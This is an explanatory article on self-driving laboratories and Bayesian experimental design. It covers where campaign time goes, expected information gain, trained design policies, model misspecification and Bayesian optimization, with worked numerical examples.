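# Self-driving laboratories and optimal experimental design: how far computation can shorten experimental work

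## Where the time in a laboratory campaign goes

A self-driving laboratory (SDL) is an automated laboratory in which software chooses each experiment from the results of earlier ones and machines carry it out. Chemists use SDLs to find the temperature, solvent and catalyst that give a reaction its highest yield. Materials scientists use them to look for better alloys and thin films, and biologists have used them to screen drugs and to study yeast. Optimal experimental design is the mathematics of choosing experiments. It scores each possible next experiment by how useful its result is likely to be.

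King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for laboratories where the selection of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed loop. A robot arm that works through a chemist's list of 500 mixtures is ordinary laboratory automation. It becomes part of a self-driving laboratory once the result of mixture 20 can change the choice of mixture 21.

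The main attraction of self-driving laboratories is speed. According to *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they should perform experiments faster, more intelligently and more reliably than conventional methods, and with richer records. Working faster shortens each experiment, while choosing experiments more intelligently reduces the number needed, and the two savings differ greatly in size.

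### One pass through the loop

A campaign is a series of experiments that a laboratory runs toward one goal. A round is one pass of the loop, and it can contain a single experiment or a batch that runs together. Take a campaign to raise the yield of a reaction. The steps of a round are as follows:

1. Choose. Software takes the results so far and picks the next conditions, say 80 °C with twice the catalyst.
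2. Prepare. A program translates the choice into machine instructions, and a robot or a person weighs and mixes the ingredients.
3. Run. The reaction proceeds for as long as the chemistry takes.
4. Measure. An instrument records a signal from the product.
5. Analyze. Software converts the signal into a yield and checks whether something went wrong, such as a blocked needle.
6. Update. The software revises its model of how yield depends on the conditions, and the next choice starts from the revised model.

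Choosing, analyzing and updating are thought-bound, meaning that how long they take depends on how fast someone or something can reason. Other steps are world-bound, meaning that they depend on physical processes and faster reasoning does not speed them up. These include running the reaction, waiting for a delivery and leaving a coating outdoors for a year to see whether it peels. Preparation and measurement are also mostly world-bound, although better equipment can shorten them a good deal.

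Some fields have very little work that depends on the physical world. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical disciplines may accelerate first under AI, because programs such as the proof checker Lean can verify results automatically. Chemists have no equivalent program to verify their results. Hur and Lee argue in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) that AI agents can now handle much of the planning, analysis and writing in research, which leaves the physical experiment as the "rate-limiter".

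### The time formula

The length of a campaign has three parts:

**Total time = setup + (number of rounds × duration of one round) + final validation**

Setup includes building and calibrating the equipment, ordering materials and deciding what to optimize. Final validation includes repeating the best result and checking that it holds outside the apparatus that produced it. The search comes between these two stages and is the part that a self-driving laboratory automates.

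A search of *N* experiments, run in batches of *b*, takes *N* / *b* rounds. If each round lasts *d*, the search takes (*N* / *b*) × *d*. Running fewer experiments, putting more in each batch or shortening each round reduces this time.

The laboratory can run fewer experiments (a smaller *N*) if it chooses them well. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology, describes a 2021 project in which software tuned a test of enzyme activity after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings. This is less impressive than it sounds, since few biologists would have tried all the combinations, but the principle is sound.

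It can also keep the same number of experiments but run more of them at once (a larger *b*), which means fewer rounds. Or it can shorten each round (a smaller *d*) with faster robots, reactions or measurements, or by spending less time deciding.

Hur and Lee use a coarser division, in which an SDL loses time through too many rounds or through rounds that take too long. They examine the first problem in antibody production and the second in a laboratory they are building for 3D-printed metals. They have yet to test how much time fixing either problem would save. Splitting the first problem into *N* and *b* is useful because better choices of experiments reduce *N*, while *b* depends largely on equipment.

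The three quantities also interact. The software has to choose all the experiments in a batch before it has results from any of them, so a larger batch may mean that more experiments are needed in total to reach the same goal. A larger batch may also lengthen the round if one robot has to prepare the samples one at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory needs 60 experiments to find good conditions for a reaction, and it runs them one after another, day and night. Each takes 2 hours of thinking (choosing, analyzing and updating combined), 3 hours of preparation, 12 hours of reaction and 1 hour of measurement. That makes 18 hours per experiment and 1,080 hours in all, or 45 days.

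| Change to the campaign | Rounds | Hours per round | Length of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 18 | 45 days |
| Thinking becomes instant | 60 | 16 | 40 days |
| Reaction takes 6 hours instead of 12 | 60 | 12 | 30 days |
| Only ten experiments needed, thinking as slow as before | 10 | 18 | 7.5 days |
| Only ten experiments needed, thinking instant | 10 | 16 | 6.7 days |

Making the thinking instantaneous would save five days. Choosing experiments well enough to reach the goal in ten would save 37.5 days, even if the thinking were no faster. Better choices save far more time here because each skipped experiment avoids 16 hours of physical work.

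The search would still be shorter even if choosing each experiment took much longer. With ten experiments, the laboratory could take 92 hours to choose each one before the search again took 45 days. An hour of computing to choose an experiment matters little when the experiment takes most of a day, but it would be a serious delay if the experiment took ten seconds.

Running experiments in batches can also shorten the search, but how much depends on whether the laboratory can process samples in parallel. If it runs the original 60 experiments in six batches of ten, and its equipment can prepare and measure ten samples in the time of one, the search takes 4.5 days. If a single technician prepares and measures the samples one by one, each batch takes 54 hours and the search takes 13.5 days. Both figures assume that 60 experiments are still enough when the software updates its model only after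 every tenth result.

The table leaves out setup and validation. If these take 30 days and 15 days, cutting the search from 60 experiments to ten shortens the whole project from 90 days to 52.5. A sixfold speedup in the search therefore makes the project only about 1.7 times faster. Claims about the speed of an SDL can differ by this much depending only on which stages they count.

### Amdahl's law

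The part of a job that is not sped up limits the total gain, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) is about computers that divide a calculation among many processors, but the same arithmetic applies to laboratories. If work that takes up a fraction *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the invented campaign, thinking takes 2 hours of every 18, so *p* is one ninth. Faster thinking could therefore make the campaign at most 1.125 times faster, however large *s* is, which would shorten it from 45 days to 40.

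The law assumes a fixed amount of work. Choosing better experiments avoids the law's limit within the search by reducing the work required, but it does not shorten setup or validation.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply the same kind of arithmetic to a whole research project, a hypothetical one lasting 36 months, about the length of a PhD. Cognitive tasks take 24 months and physical experiments take 12, of which three are biological waiting that cannot be shortened, such as the growth of cells or tumors. Making the cognitive tasks 100 times faster cuts the project to 12.2 months. Making the other nine months of physical work 25 times faster as well cuts it to 3.6 months, 83% of which is biological waiting.

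Faster thinking saves much more time in that example than in the invented campaign, where instant thought saved only a ninth of the time, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything from reading the literature to publishing the paper. Their split has some support. Eight senior biomedical researchers, looking back on their own projects, which averaged 72 months, put 73% of the time in cognitive tasks. But "cognitive" here covers more than thought-bound work, because it includes ethics approval and publication, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people, and faster reasoning does not shorten that wait. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers spend only about six hours on a review.

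Better thinking could also reduce the total below 12.2 months. The model assumes that faster cognition leaves all 12 months of physical work in place. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately excluded the possibility that computation might replace experiments because it was too hard to predict. Yet the invented campaign made its largest saving by avoiding experiments.

### From Lindley's measure to the robot scientists

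The idea of scoring an experiment before running it is much older than self-driving laboratories. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) applied Claude Shannon's information theory, developed for communication, to experimental design. The measure, now called expected information gain, is the average amount by which a result would reduce uncertainty. It starts from a probability distribution that represents what the experimenter already believes about the unknown quantity. Lindley intended it for cases where the purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

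Machines that could act on such a score took several more decades to arrive. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King and colleagues later built the robot scientist Adam to study baker's yeast. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Adam's designers described its closed loop in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions. Adam's task was to find the genes behind "locally orphan" enzymes, which *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes as enzymes that biologists know to exist in an organism without knowing which gene encodes them. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes, then tested them by growing yeast.

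*Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day. Running so many experiments in parallel gives a large *b*, but it did not make any single yeast culture grow faster.

Adam's successor, Eve (2015), worked on early drug discovery, where the standard method is to test every compound in a library. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, the paper that introduced Eve, calls this slow and wasteful, and objects that it makes no use of what is learned during screening. Eve instead tested a random subset of the library, retested the hits to remove false positives, and used machine learning to choose which compounds to try next. Its best-known result was that an anticancer compound might also work against malaria. King regards Adam as the ancestor of machines that reason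 about hypotheses and Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory. He built both, so he is not a neutral source, but *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* also treats the pair as the template for later systems.

Self-driving laboratories spread through chemistry and materials science during the 2010s and 2020s, as robots and machine-learning software became easier to connect. The review *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (2024) also drew on working examples from drug discovery and genomics. King's more recent examples include A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, SAMPLE, which designs and tests proteins, and Fast-Cat, which maps the trade-offs between a catalyst's qualities. Discussion has since turned to access. *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) considers central facilities and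 networks that would let more researchers use such equipment.

On September 30, 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that its researchers had updated the robot Eve with large language models and automated reasoning, and that the new system had made discoveries about yeast. The announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), quotes King, who expects such systems to reduce the time it takes to answer complex scientific questions.

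*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) illustrates where the time goes. Software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, linked the patterns to measurements of amino acids inside the cells, and produced 1,933 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that extra arginine changes how well yeast tolerates caffeine. Language models then turned selected hypotheses into experimental plans. Robots grew the yeast on small plates, one plate per hypothesis, and every experiment needed 20 hours of cultivation. Testing all 1,933 hypotheses one plate at a time would take nearly four and a half years for cultivation alone.

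Brunnsåker and colleagues tested nine of the software's predictions. Some held, such as the prediction that caffeine would harm yeast more when arginine was present. Others failed. For example, lysine protected yeast against a very sugary medium, although the software had predicted the opposite. People still had to prepare stock solutions, move some of the plates, carry files between machines that weren't on the same network, and check each plan for safety.

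One of the nine hypotheses, that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, needed no new experiment. An earlier experiment had used proline as a control, so the system's database already held the relevant data. The data showed no such effect, so the hypothesis moved down the list after a database query instead of another 20 hours of growth. Another hypothesis, that aminoadipate would help yeast withstand formic acid, came from the data of an earlier experiment. The software picked the remaining seven by weight, which is the strength of the statistical link between a pattern and an amino acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that a larger version of the system will have to select its hypotheses strictly to get the most information from each run. Lindley's measure addresses this problem.

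## How Bayesian experimental design scores a possible experiment

Bayesian experimental design usually scores a possible experiment by its expected information gain (EIG), which Lindley introduced. The calculation requires the experimenter's prior beliefs and a model of how the experiment works.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior assigns a probability to each possible value of the unknown quantity, reflecting what the experimenter believes before the experiment. The likelihood is the model of the experiment, which gives the probability of every result for each possible value of the unknown. After the experiment, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed result under that value, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled products are the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

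Suppose a chemist thinks a batch of catalyst is equally likely to be active or spoiled. An active batch turns a test solution blue 90% of the time, and a spoiled one does so 30% of the time. The probability that the batch is active and the solution turns blue is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that it is spoiled and the solution turns blue is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the solution turns blue, the probability that the batch is active therefore rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

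Priors can come from earlier experiments. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe a University of Minnesota laboratory that measured the potency of drug batches. It gave six evenly spaced doses to groups of ten mice and estimated the dose that would kill half of them. The laboratory had run 54 of these experiments on one drug, always with the same design because it was convenient. Chaloner and Verdinelli turned the 54 estimates into a prior for the next batch. With such a prior, the laboratory can avoid doses that will almost certainly kill every mouse or none, since it can already predict those results.

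### The formula

EIG is the average drop in entropy from the prior to the posterior. Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty. When *n* values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, so two equally likely values carry 1 bit of uncertainty and sixteen carry 4 bits. The formula is:

**EIG(ξ) = E[ H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | y, ξ)] ]**

- ξ (xi) is the design, meaning everything about the experiment that the experimenter controls, such as the temperature.
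- θ (theta) is the unknown quantity.
- y is the result of the experiment.
- p(θ) is the prior, and p(θ | y, ξ) is the posterior after design ξ has given result y.
- H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over all possible values of θ.
- E is the average over all possible results, each weighted by its probability according to the prior and the likelihood.

The score has to be an average over possible results because nobody knows the result in advance. A surprising result can leave the experimenter more uncertain than before, but uncertainty never increases on average.

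Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, also give an equivalent form that is often easier to work with:

**EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ) ]**

The first term measures how predictable the result would be to someone who knew θ, and the second how predictable it is to someone who has only the prior. An experiment therefore scores well if its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew θ. An experiment with a broken instrument that gives random readings scores zero, because knowing θ would not help predict them.

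EIG suits an experimenter whose goal is to learn θ. Chaloner and Verdinelli treat choosing an experiment as a more general decision problem, in which the experimenter first states how useful each outcome would be and then picks the design with the highest expected usefulness. Information is one possible measure of usefulness. A design that is best for estimating a quantity may not be best for making predictions. A chemist who only wants the highest yield has little use for precise knowledge of the conditions that give low yields, and Bayesian optimization uses scores made for finding the highest value.

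### Sixteen possible temperatures

Suppose a material changes phase at one of 16 equally likely temperatures, numbered 1 to 16. The prior entropy is therefore 4 bits. To test a temperature, the laboratory heats a fresh sample to it and checks whether the sample has changed phase. The test is noiseless, so it shows for certain whether the material changes phase at or below that temperature.

A test at temperature 8 leaves eight candidates whatever the result, so the entropy falls from 4 bits to 3 and the EIG is 1 bit. In a test at temperature 1, there is a 1/16 chance that the sample has changed, which would leave one candidate and gain all 4 bits. Otherwise, 15 candidates remain and the gain is only 0.09 bits. The EIG of this test is the average of the two gains, weighted by their probabilities, or about 0.34 bits.

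| Tested temperature | Chance that the sample has changed | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 |

Always running the test with the highest score halves the candidates each time, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, which takes four tests. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer, because a yes-or-no test yields at most 1 bit on average and the laboratory needs 4 bits. A scan that starts at temperature 1 and works upward needs 8.4 tests on average and up to 15. At 18 hours per test, the length of a round in the earlier invented campaign, halving takes three days, while the scan takes more than six days on average and more than 11 at worst.

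### Why the score is costly to compute

The example is easy because θ has 16 possible values and y has two. In a real experiment, θ may be a dozen reaction rates and y a whole spectrum. The term p(y | ξ) in the second formula is then hard to compute, because it is the probability of the result averaged over every possible value of θ, and usually no formula gives it directly.

The standard way around this is nested Monte Carlo, which replaces exact averages with averages over random draws. For one candidate design, it works as follows:

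1. Draw a value of θ from the prior and simulate a result y.
2. Calculate the probability of y under that value of θ.
3. Draw *M* fresh values of θ and average the probability of y under each of them, which estimates p(y | ξ).
4. Take the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 *N* times and average the differences.

Step 3 is an average inside another average, so scoring a single design takes *N* × *M* likelihood evaluations, or about a million with 10,000 outer draws and 100 inner draws. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error for most problems falls no faster than C^(−2/3), where C is the total amount of computation. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary Monte Carlo average. The estimate is also biased, because the logarithm of a noisy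 average is not, on average, the logarithm of the true value.

Software has to do this for many candidate designs. In an adaptive campaign, it also has to update the posterior after each result and score the designs again.

One remedy combines estimates that use different numbers of inner draws so that the bias cancels, which restores the ordinary Monte Carlo convergence rate. A more common remedy is a variational bound. The software fits an approximation to p(y | ξ) once and reuses it for every simulated result, instead of estimating p(y | ξ) from scratch each time. The amounts of computation for the inner and outer steps then add instead of multiplying.

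The direction of the approximation's error is predictable. Approximating p(y | ξ) gives a value at or above the true EIG, while approximating the posterior gives a value at or below it. Software that searches for a good design normally maximizes a lower bound on the EIG, adjusting the approximation and the design together. If it maximized an upper bound, a design could score well merely because the approximation was poor for that design.

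### Training a policy before the experiment

Even with these shortcuts, the software has to compute between experiments. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) moved nearly all of that computation to before the campaign. They trained a policy, a neural network that takes all the designs and results so far and outputs the next design.

To train the policy, a program draws a value of θ from the prior and simulates a campaign in which the policy chooses every experiment. The program then compares how well the drawn value and a set of other draws explain the simulated results. If the drawn value stands out clearly, the campaign was informative. The program adjusts the network to make the drawn value stand out more, then starts again with a new draw.

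The main test was to find two hidden sources from 30 measurements of their combined signal, which weakens with distance. The policy learned to search in a spiral until it met a strong signal and then to measure repeatedly nearby. It made all 30 choices in 0.047 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a method that optimized each step during the experiment took 8,963 seconds, or about two and a half hours. The policy also gained more information, at least 10.9 nats compared with about 9 for the slower method (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

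*Deep Adaptive Design* required a likelihood with an explicit formula. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to simulators that can generate results but have no such formula. This matters for laboratory science, where a simulator is often easier to build than a likelihood formula. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) introduces a policy that can incorporate new background knowledge when it is used.

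*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes such policies as shifting computation to training. In the time formula for a campaign, this moves the work from every round into setup. The step-by-step method in the two-source test needed about five minutes per choice. An online survey can't keep a participant waiting that long between questions, so a trained policy makes adaptive surveys possible. In the invented campaign of 60 rounds, however, five minutes per choice adds up to only five hours out of 45 days.

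Training could easily take longer than that. In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) gave each method they compared 12 hours of training on a high-end AI chip, a deliberately generous amount. The laboratory loses no time if it trains the policy while waiting for a delivery, or if it uses the same policy in many campaigns. For a single slow campaign, though, the main reason to train a policy is that it may choose better experiments.

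Slow laboratories also have time to keep computing during the campaign. In *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) paused a simulated campaign partway through, updated the posterior with the results so far, and trained the policy further for the remaining experiments. In a test of 20 questions about how people value delayed rewards, one such update after the tenth question raised the total information from 4.8 nats to 6.7. In the task of finding hidden sources, about a minute of extra computation produced a clear gain.

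### Choosing one step or planning several

A trained policy can also plan ahead, whereas the traditional method picks the experiment with the highest EIG as if it were the last. This works perfectly for the 16 temperatures, where each test gains the full bit that a yes-or-no answer can yield, but it does not always work.

Foster and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of cutting a line twice so that the pieces are as even as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but the best second cut is then a quarter of the way from one end, which leaves pieces of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Someone who plans both cuts together puts them at 1/3 and 2/3.

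The same effect appeared in an experiment small enough to calculate exactly. A source lay somewhere on a line, most probably near zero, and the experimenter could take two measurements. The one-step method measured at zero first. The trained policy first measured at about −0.4, which was a worse measurement on its own, and then searched to the right. Over both measurements, the policy gained more information than the exact one-step method.

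Planning requires knowing how many experiments are left, because a broad exploratory measurement is worth more with 20 experiments to go than with one. Kerrigan and colleagues tested this by giving some policies the current step number as an extra input. On the task of finding hidden sources, this raised the information gain of Deep Adaptive Design from 12.1 nats to about 15.5 with one type of network, and from 5.7 to 14.3 with another. These improvements are larger than many of the differences between published methods, so earlier comparisons may have reflected details of the networks as much as the methods.

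It is hard to say how much planning contributes in general. Foster and colleagues suggest that their policy beat the step-by-step method in the two-source test partly because it planned ahead and partly because the step-by-step method had to rely on rough approximations of the posterior. In later tests, planning did not always give better results. On an economics task in which people compare baskets of goods, Hedman and colleagues report about 13.3 nats for a one-step method and at most 11.5 for the original trained policy, whose training tended to get stuck on poor solutions.

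Kerrigan and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison so far, on eight tasks, and no method was best on all of them. On several tasks, a well-tuned list of experiments fixed in advance did surprisingly well. They take this as a sign that those tasks don't distinguish well between methods, but it may also mean that some experiments gain little from adapting to earlier results. A laboratory could run the experiments on such a list in parallel, without waiting for results between rounds.

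### When the model is wrong

All these scores depend on the likelihood being right. Suppose the material in the example changes phase twice, at temperatures 3 and 12, but the model allows only one change. The software tests temperatures 8, 4, 2 and 3 and places the change at 3. The posterior entropy is now zero, so every further test has an EIG of zero. The laboratory stops without heating a sample above temperature 8, even if a sample at 12 would look plainly different.

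This happens because EIG accounts for uncertainty about θ within the model but not uncertainty about the model itself. Even if the model is wrong, the software chooses the experiments expected to reveal most about that model's parameters. Rainforth and colleagues point to fitting a straight line as an extreme case. The EIG for the line's slope and intercept is always highest at the two ends of the range, so the software tests only there. This is the right choice if the relationship really is a line, but if it is a curve, the laboratory collects no data from the middle, where the data would have revealed the mistake.

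Statisticians call this model misspecification. It does double harm in experimental design because the experimenter uses the model both to choose the data and to interpret them. With trained policies, the model also generates the simulated campaigns used for training. Hedman and colleagues tested policies when the real sources were in places that the prior made improbable. As the mismatch grew, the information gained by the fixed policy fell to essentially zero, while the policy they updated during the campaign still gained some.

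Other researchers have tested a wrong likelihood instead of a wrong prior. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fitted a straight line to data from a curve, searched for signal sources with a faulty model, and chose times for drawing blood to track a drug. In the search for signal sources, the prediction error of standard EIG design rose slightly as data accumulated.

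Their explanation starts from two kinds of error. The first is the gap between the true curve and the best possible line, which more data cannot close. The second is the gap between that line and the one the experimenter fits. The two errors can add up or partly cancel, depending on where the data come from. Tang and colleagues therefore multiplied EIG by two further terms. One favors experiments that resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and the other favors experiments where the two errors are likely to offset each other. The combined score gave the best predictions in all three tasks, but it has two settings that the experimenter must tune, and they do not yet have a principled way to choose them.

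Faulty data cause a similar problem. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, simulated a search for two signal-emitting objects. With clean data, standard design placed measurements close around both. When some readings were corrupt and the model did not allow for this, standard design failed to locate both objects. Their method replaces the likelihood with a rule that gives less weight to readings far from the model's predictions, both when choosing experiments and when learning from them. It found both objects, and in their tests it performed about as well as standard design when the model was right. However, the experimenter must decide how much weight to give the data before collecting any.

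*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and treats design as a game against nature. The experimenter picks the design that does best under the most harmful distortion of the distribution of results, within a set limit. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) had already noted in *Optimal experimental design* that, for methods of this kind, nobody yet knows how to choose the limit or relate it to what the experimenter knows about the model's flaws. They also describe a proposal to simulate the results with one model and interpret them with another, so that the first can include complications the second leaves out.

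A simpler repair is to allow for more noise in the observations. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that models which do this are less affected by the bias. In *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, Catanach and Das (2023) propose a separate score for how well an experiment can detect that the model is wrong, and demonstrate it on models of a spring and an F-16 aircraft. A laboratory could spend part of its budget on experiments that do well on this score. Rainforth and colleagues concede that rules of thumb may work better than EIG when nobody can build an accurate model. For example, testing all 16 temperatures takes four times as many tests as halving, but it would reveal the second phase change.

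## How Bayesian optimization searches for the best material or reaction

Most self-driving laboratories search for one very good result, such as the recipe with the highest yield. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on materials such as gels and polymer blends, and describes the search for a better formulation as the most common starting point.

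This goal changes which experiments are worth running. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, and the chemist expects a reaction at low temperature to yield anywhere from 5% to 35%. Running that reaction removes a lot of uncertainty, so it has a high EIG. But it has almost no chance of beating 70%, so a chemist who wants the highest yield should skip it.

Bayesian optimization (BO) is now the usual method for such searches in chemistry. It works as follows:

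1. Run a few initial experiments, spread widely over the search space, which is the set of all conditions the laboratory is willing to try.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results. For every untried experiment, the model gives a prediction and an estimate of how far off the prediction may be.
3. Score each candidate with an acquisition function, a formula that combines the prediction and its uncertainty.
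4. Run the candidate with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the model and go back to step 3.

The initial experiments can make up a sizable share of all the experiments in a search. The review *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools* describes a flow reactor that ran 99 reactions to map the trade-off between two products, and the first 25 were initial experiments.

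### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process (GP). It treats the yield at each temperature as an uncertain number with a bell-shaped distribution, and it treats the yields at different temperatures as correlated. Before any data come in, the model needs a prior mean *m*, a standard deviation *s* and a kernel. The kernel is the formula for how closely the results of two experiments should resemble each other. A common choice is the radial basis function. Leaving out the overall scale *s*², it is:

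**ρ(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)**

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results at conditions x and x′, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With a length scale of 20 °C, the correlation between yields is 0.88 at temperatures 10 °C apart and 0.01 at temperatures 60 °C apart.

Suppose the laboratory has run a single experiment, at x₁, and measured y₁ without error. The GP then gives the following mean μ and standard deviation σ for any other condition x, where ρ is the correlation between x and x₁:

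**μ(x) = m + ρ(y₁ − m)**

**σ(x) = s√(1 − ρ²)**

Close to the experiment, ρ is near 1, so the prediction is near the measured value and the uncertainty is small. Far away, ρ is near 0, so the prediction is close to the prior mean and the uncertainty is close to its full prior value. With several results, the calculation uses matrices but works the same way.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, recommend the GP as the baseline for small campaigns with a modest number of continuous variables. Software normally estimates the length scale by finding the value that makes the observed results most probable. The GP also needs an allowance for measurement noise, because it treats results that are high by chance as real peaks if the allowance is too small, and smooths real peaks away if the allowance is too large.

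### Two acquisition functions

Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which a new result would exceed the best one so far, counting any result that falls short as zero:

**EI(x) = (μ − y_best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − y_best) / σ**

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. EI can be high because the prediction μ is high or because the uncertainty σ is large. Choosing an experiment for its high μ is called exploitation, and choosing one for its large σ is called exploration.

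The upper confidence bound (UCB) is simpler:

**UCB(x) = μ + κσ**

The experimenter sets κ (kappa), and a larger value favors uncertain conditions more strongly.

Other acquisition functions use the same model. Probability of improvement doesn't account for the size of the gain and tends to select experiments too close to the best result so far. Entropy search is the closest to Lindley's measure because it selects the experiment that would reveal the most about where the best conditions are. It gives no weight to uncertainty that has no bearing on that question.

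### Two choices in a temperature search

Suppose a laboratory can run a reaction at any multiple of 10 °C from 60 to 120 °C. It models the yield with a GP that has a prior mean of 50%, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a length scale of 20 °C, and it assumes that measurements have no noise. The first two experiments give yields of 50% at 60 °C and 70% at 80 °C. The GP predicts 71.7% at 90 °C, slightly above the best result so far, because the yield rose between the two measurements.

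| Temperature | Prediction ± uncertainty, first choice | EI | Prediction ± uncertainty, second choice | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 61.0 ± 2.6 | 0.00 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 0.00 |
| 90 °C | 71.7 ± 5.8 | **3.27** | measured: 71 | – |
| 100 °C | 66.6 ± 11.1 | 2.93 | 65.4 ± 3.8 | 0.12 |
| 110 °C | 59.4 ± 13.9 | 1.79 | 58.2 ± 9.2 | 0.35 |
| 120 °C | 54.1 ± 14.8 | 1.06 | 53.2 ± 13.0 | **0.52** |

The software first picks 90 °C, which has the highest predicted yield. The reaction gives 71%, a new best, and the software refits the model. The yield has leveled off, so the prediction for 100 °C drops a little. The uncertainty of that prediction shrinks from 11.1 percentage points to 3.8.

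The software then picks 120 °C, even though it has the lowest predicted yield in the table. The chance of beating 71% is about 9% at 120 °C and 7% at 100 °C, but a success would add about 6 percentage points on average at 120 °C, compared with less than 2 at 100 °C. The experiment probably won't beat 71%, but it is still the best use of the next round if the model is right.

The acquisition function also affects which temperature to test first. With κ = 2, UCB would have started at 100 °C. A chemist who wanted to learn the whole curve would have started at 120 °C, where the uncertainty was greatest.

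### More than one goal

Chemists usually want a reaction that has a high yield, makes few by-products (high selectivity), and is cheap. They can combine these goals into a weighted sum and optimize that, but they then have to decide how much each goal matters before seeing what trade-offs are possible.

The alternative is to search for the Pareto front, the set of results where no goal can improve without another getting worse. BO software often measures progress toward it by hypervolume. With two goals, this is the area of all combinations that the laboratory can already match or beat. Suppose one recipe gives 80% yield and 60% selectivity, and another gives 60% yield and 85% selectivity. Measured from zero, the combinations that these recipes match or beat cover an area of 6,300. A recipe with 75% for both would raise this to 6,525, although it is worse than the first recipe on yield and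 worse than the second on selectivity. Expected hypervolume improvement scores each candidate by the average area it would add.

Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, used this kind of score at the drug company Roche to search among about 88,000 possible conditions for a nickel-catalyzed reaction, running experiments in plates of 96 small vials. The search found conditions with 76% yield and 92% selectivity, while chemists found no successful conditions with the two plates they designed.

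### Solvents and other categories

Solvents, unlike temperatures, have no natural order or distance between them. The simplest encoding, one-hot, gives each solvent its own yes-or-no variable. This makes every pair of solvents equally different, so a good result in methanol is no more useful for predicting the result in ethanol than in water.

Chemists can instead describe each solvent by its measured or calculated properties, so that similar solvents get similar numbers. *Frugal Sampling Strategies for Navigating Complex Reaction Spaces* reports that an encoding based on molecular structure has given better models than one-hot encoding, though the encoding is proprietary. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe another method, in which the model learns from the results which categories behave alike. The laboratory then doesn't have to pick the right chemical properties in advance, but it has to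 test enough categories for the similarities to show.

### Constraints and failed experiments

Some restrictions are known beforehand. Before starting the search, Sin and colleagues removed unsafe mixtures and recipes that would heat a solvent above its boiling point. Other restrictions are discovered only in the laboratory, such as when a film peels off or an alloy forms the wrong crystal phase. For these, the software can fit a second model that predicts the chance of success, then multiply the acquisition score by that chance. A candidate with an EI of 4 points and a 30% chance of working scores 1.2, so it ranks below one with an EI of 2 points and a 90% chance, which scores 1.8.

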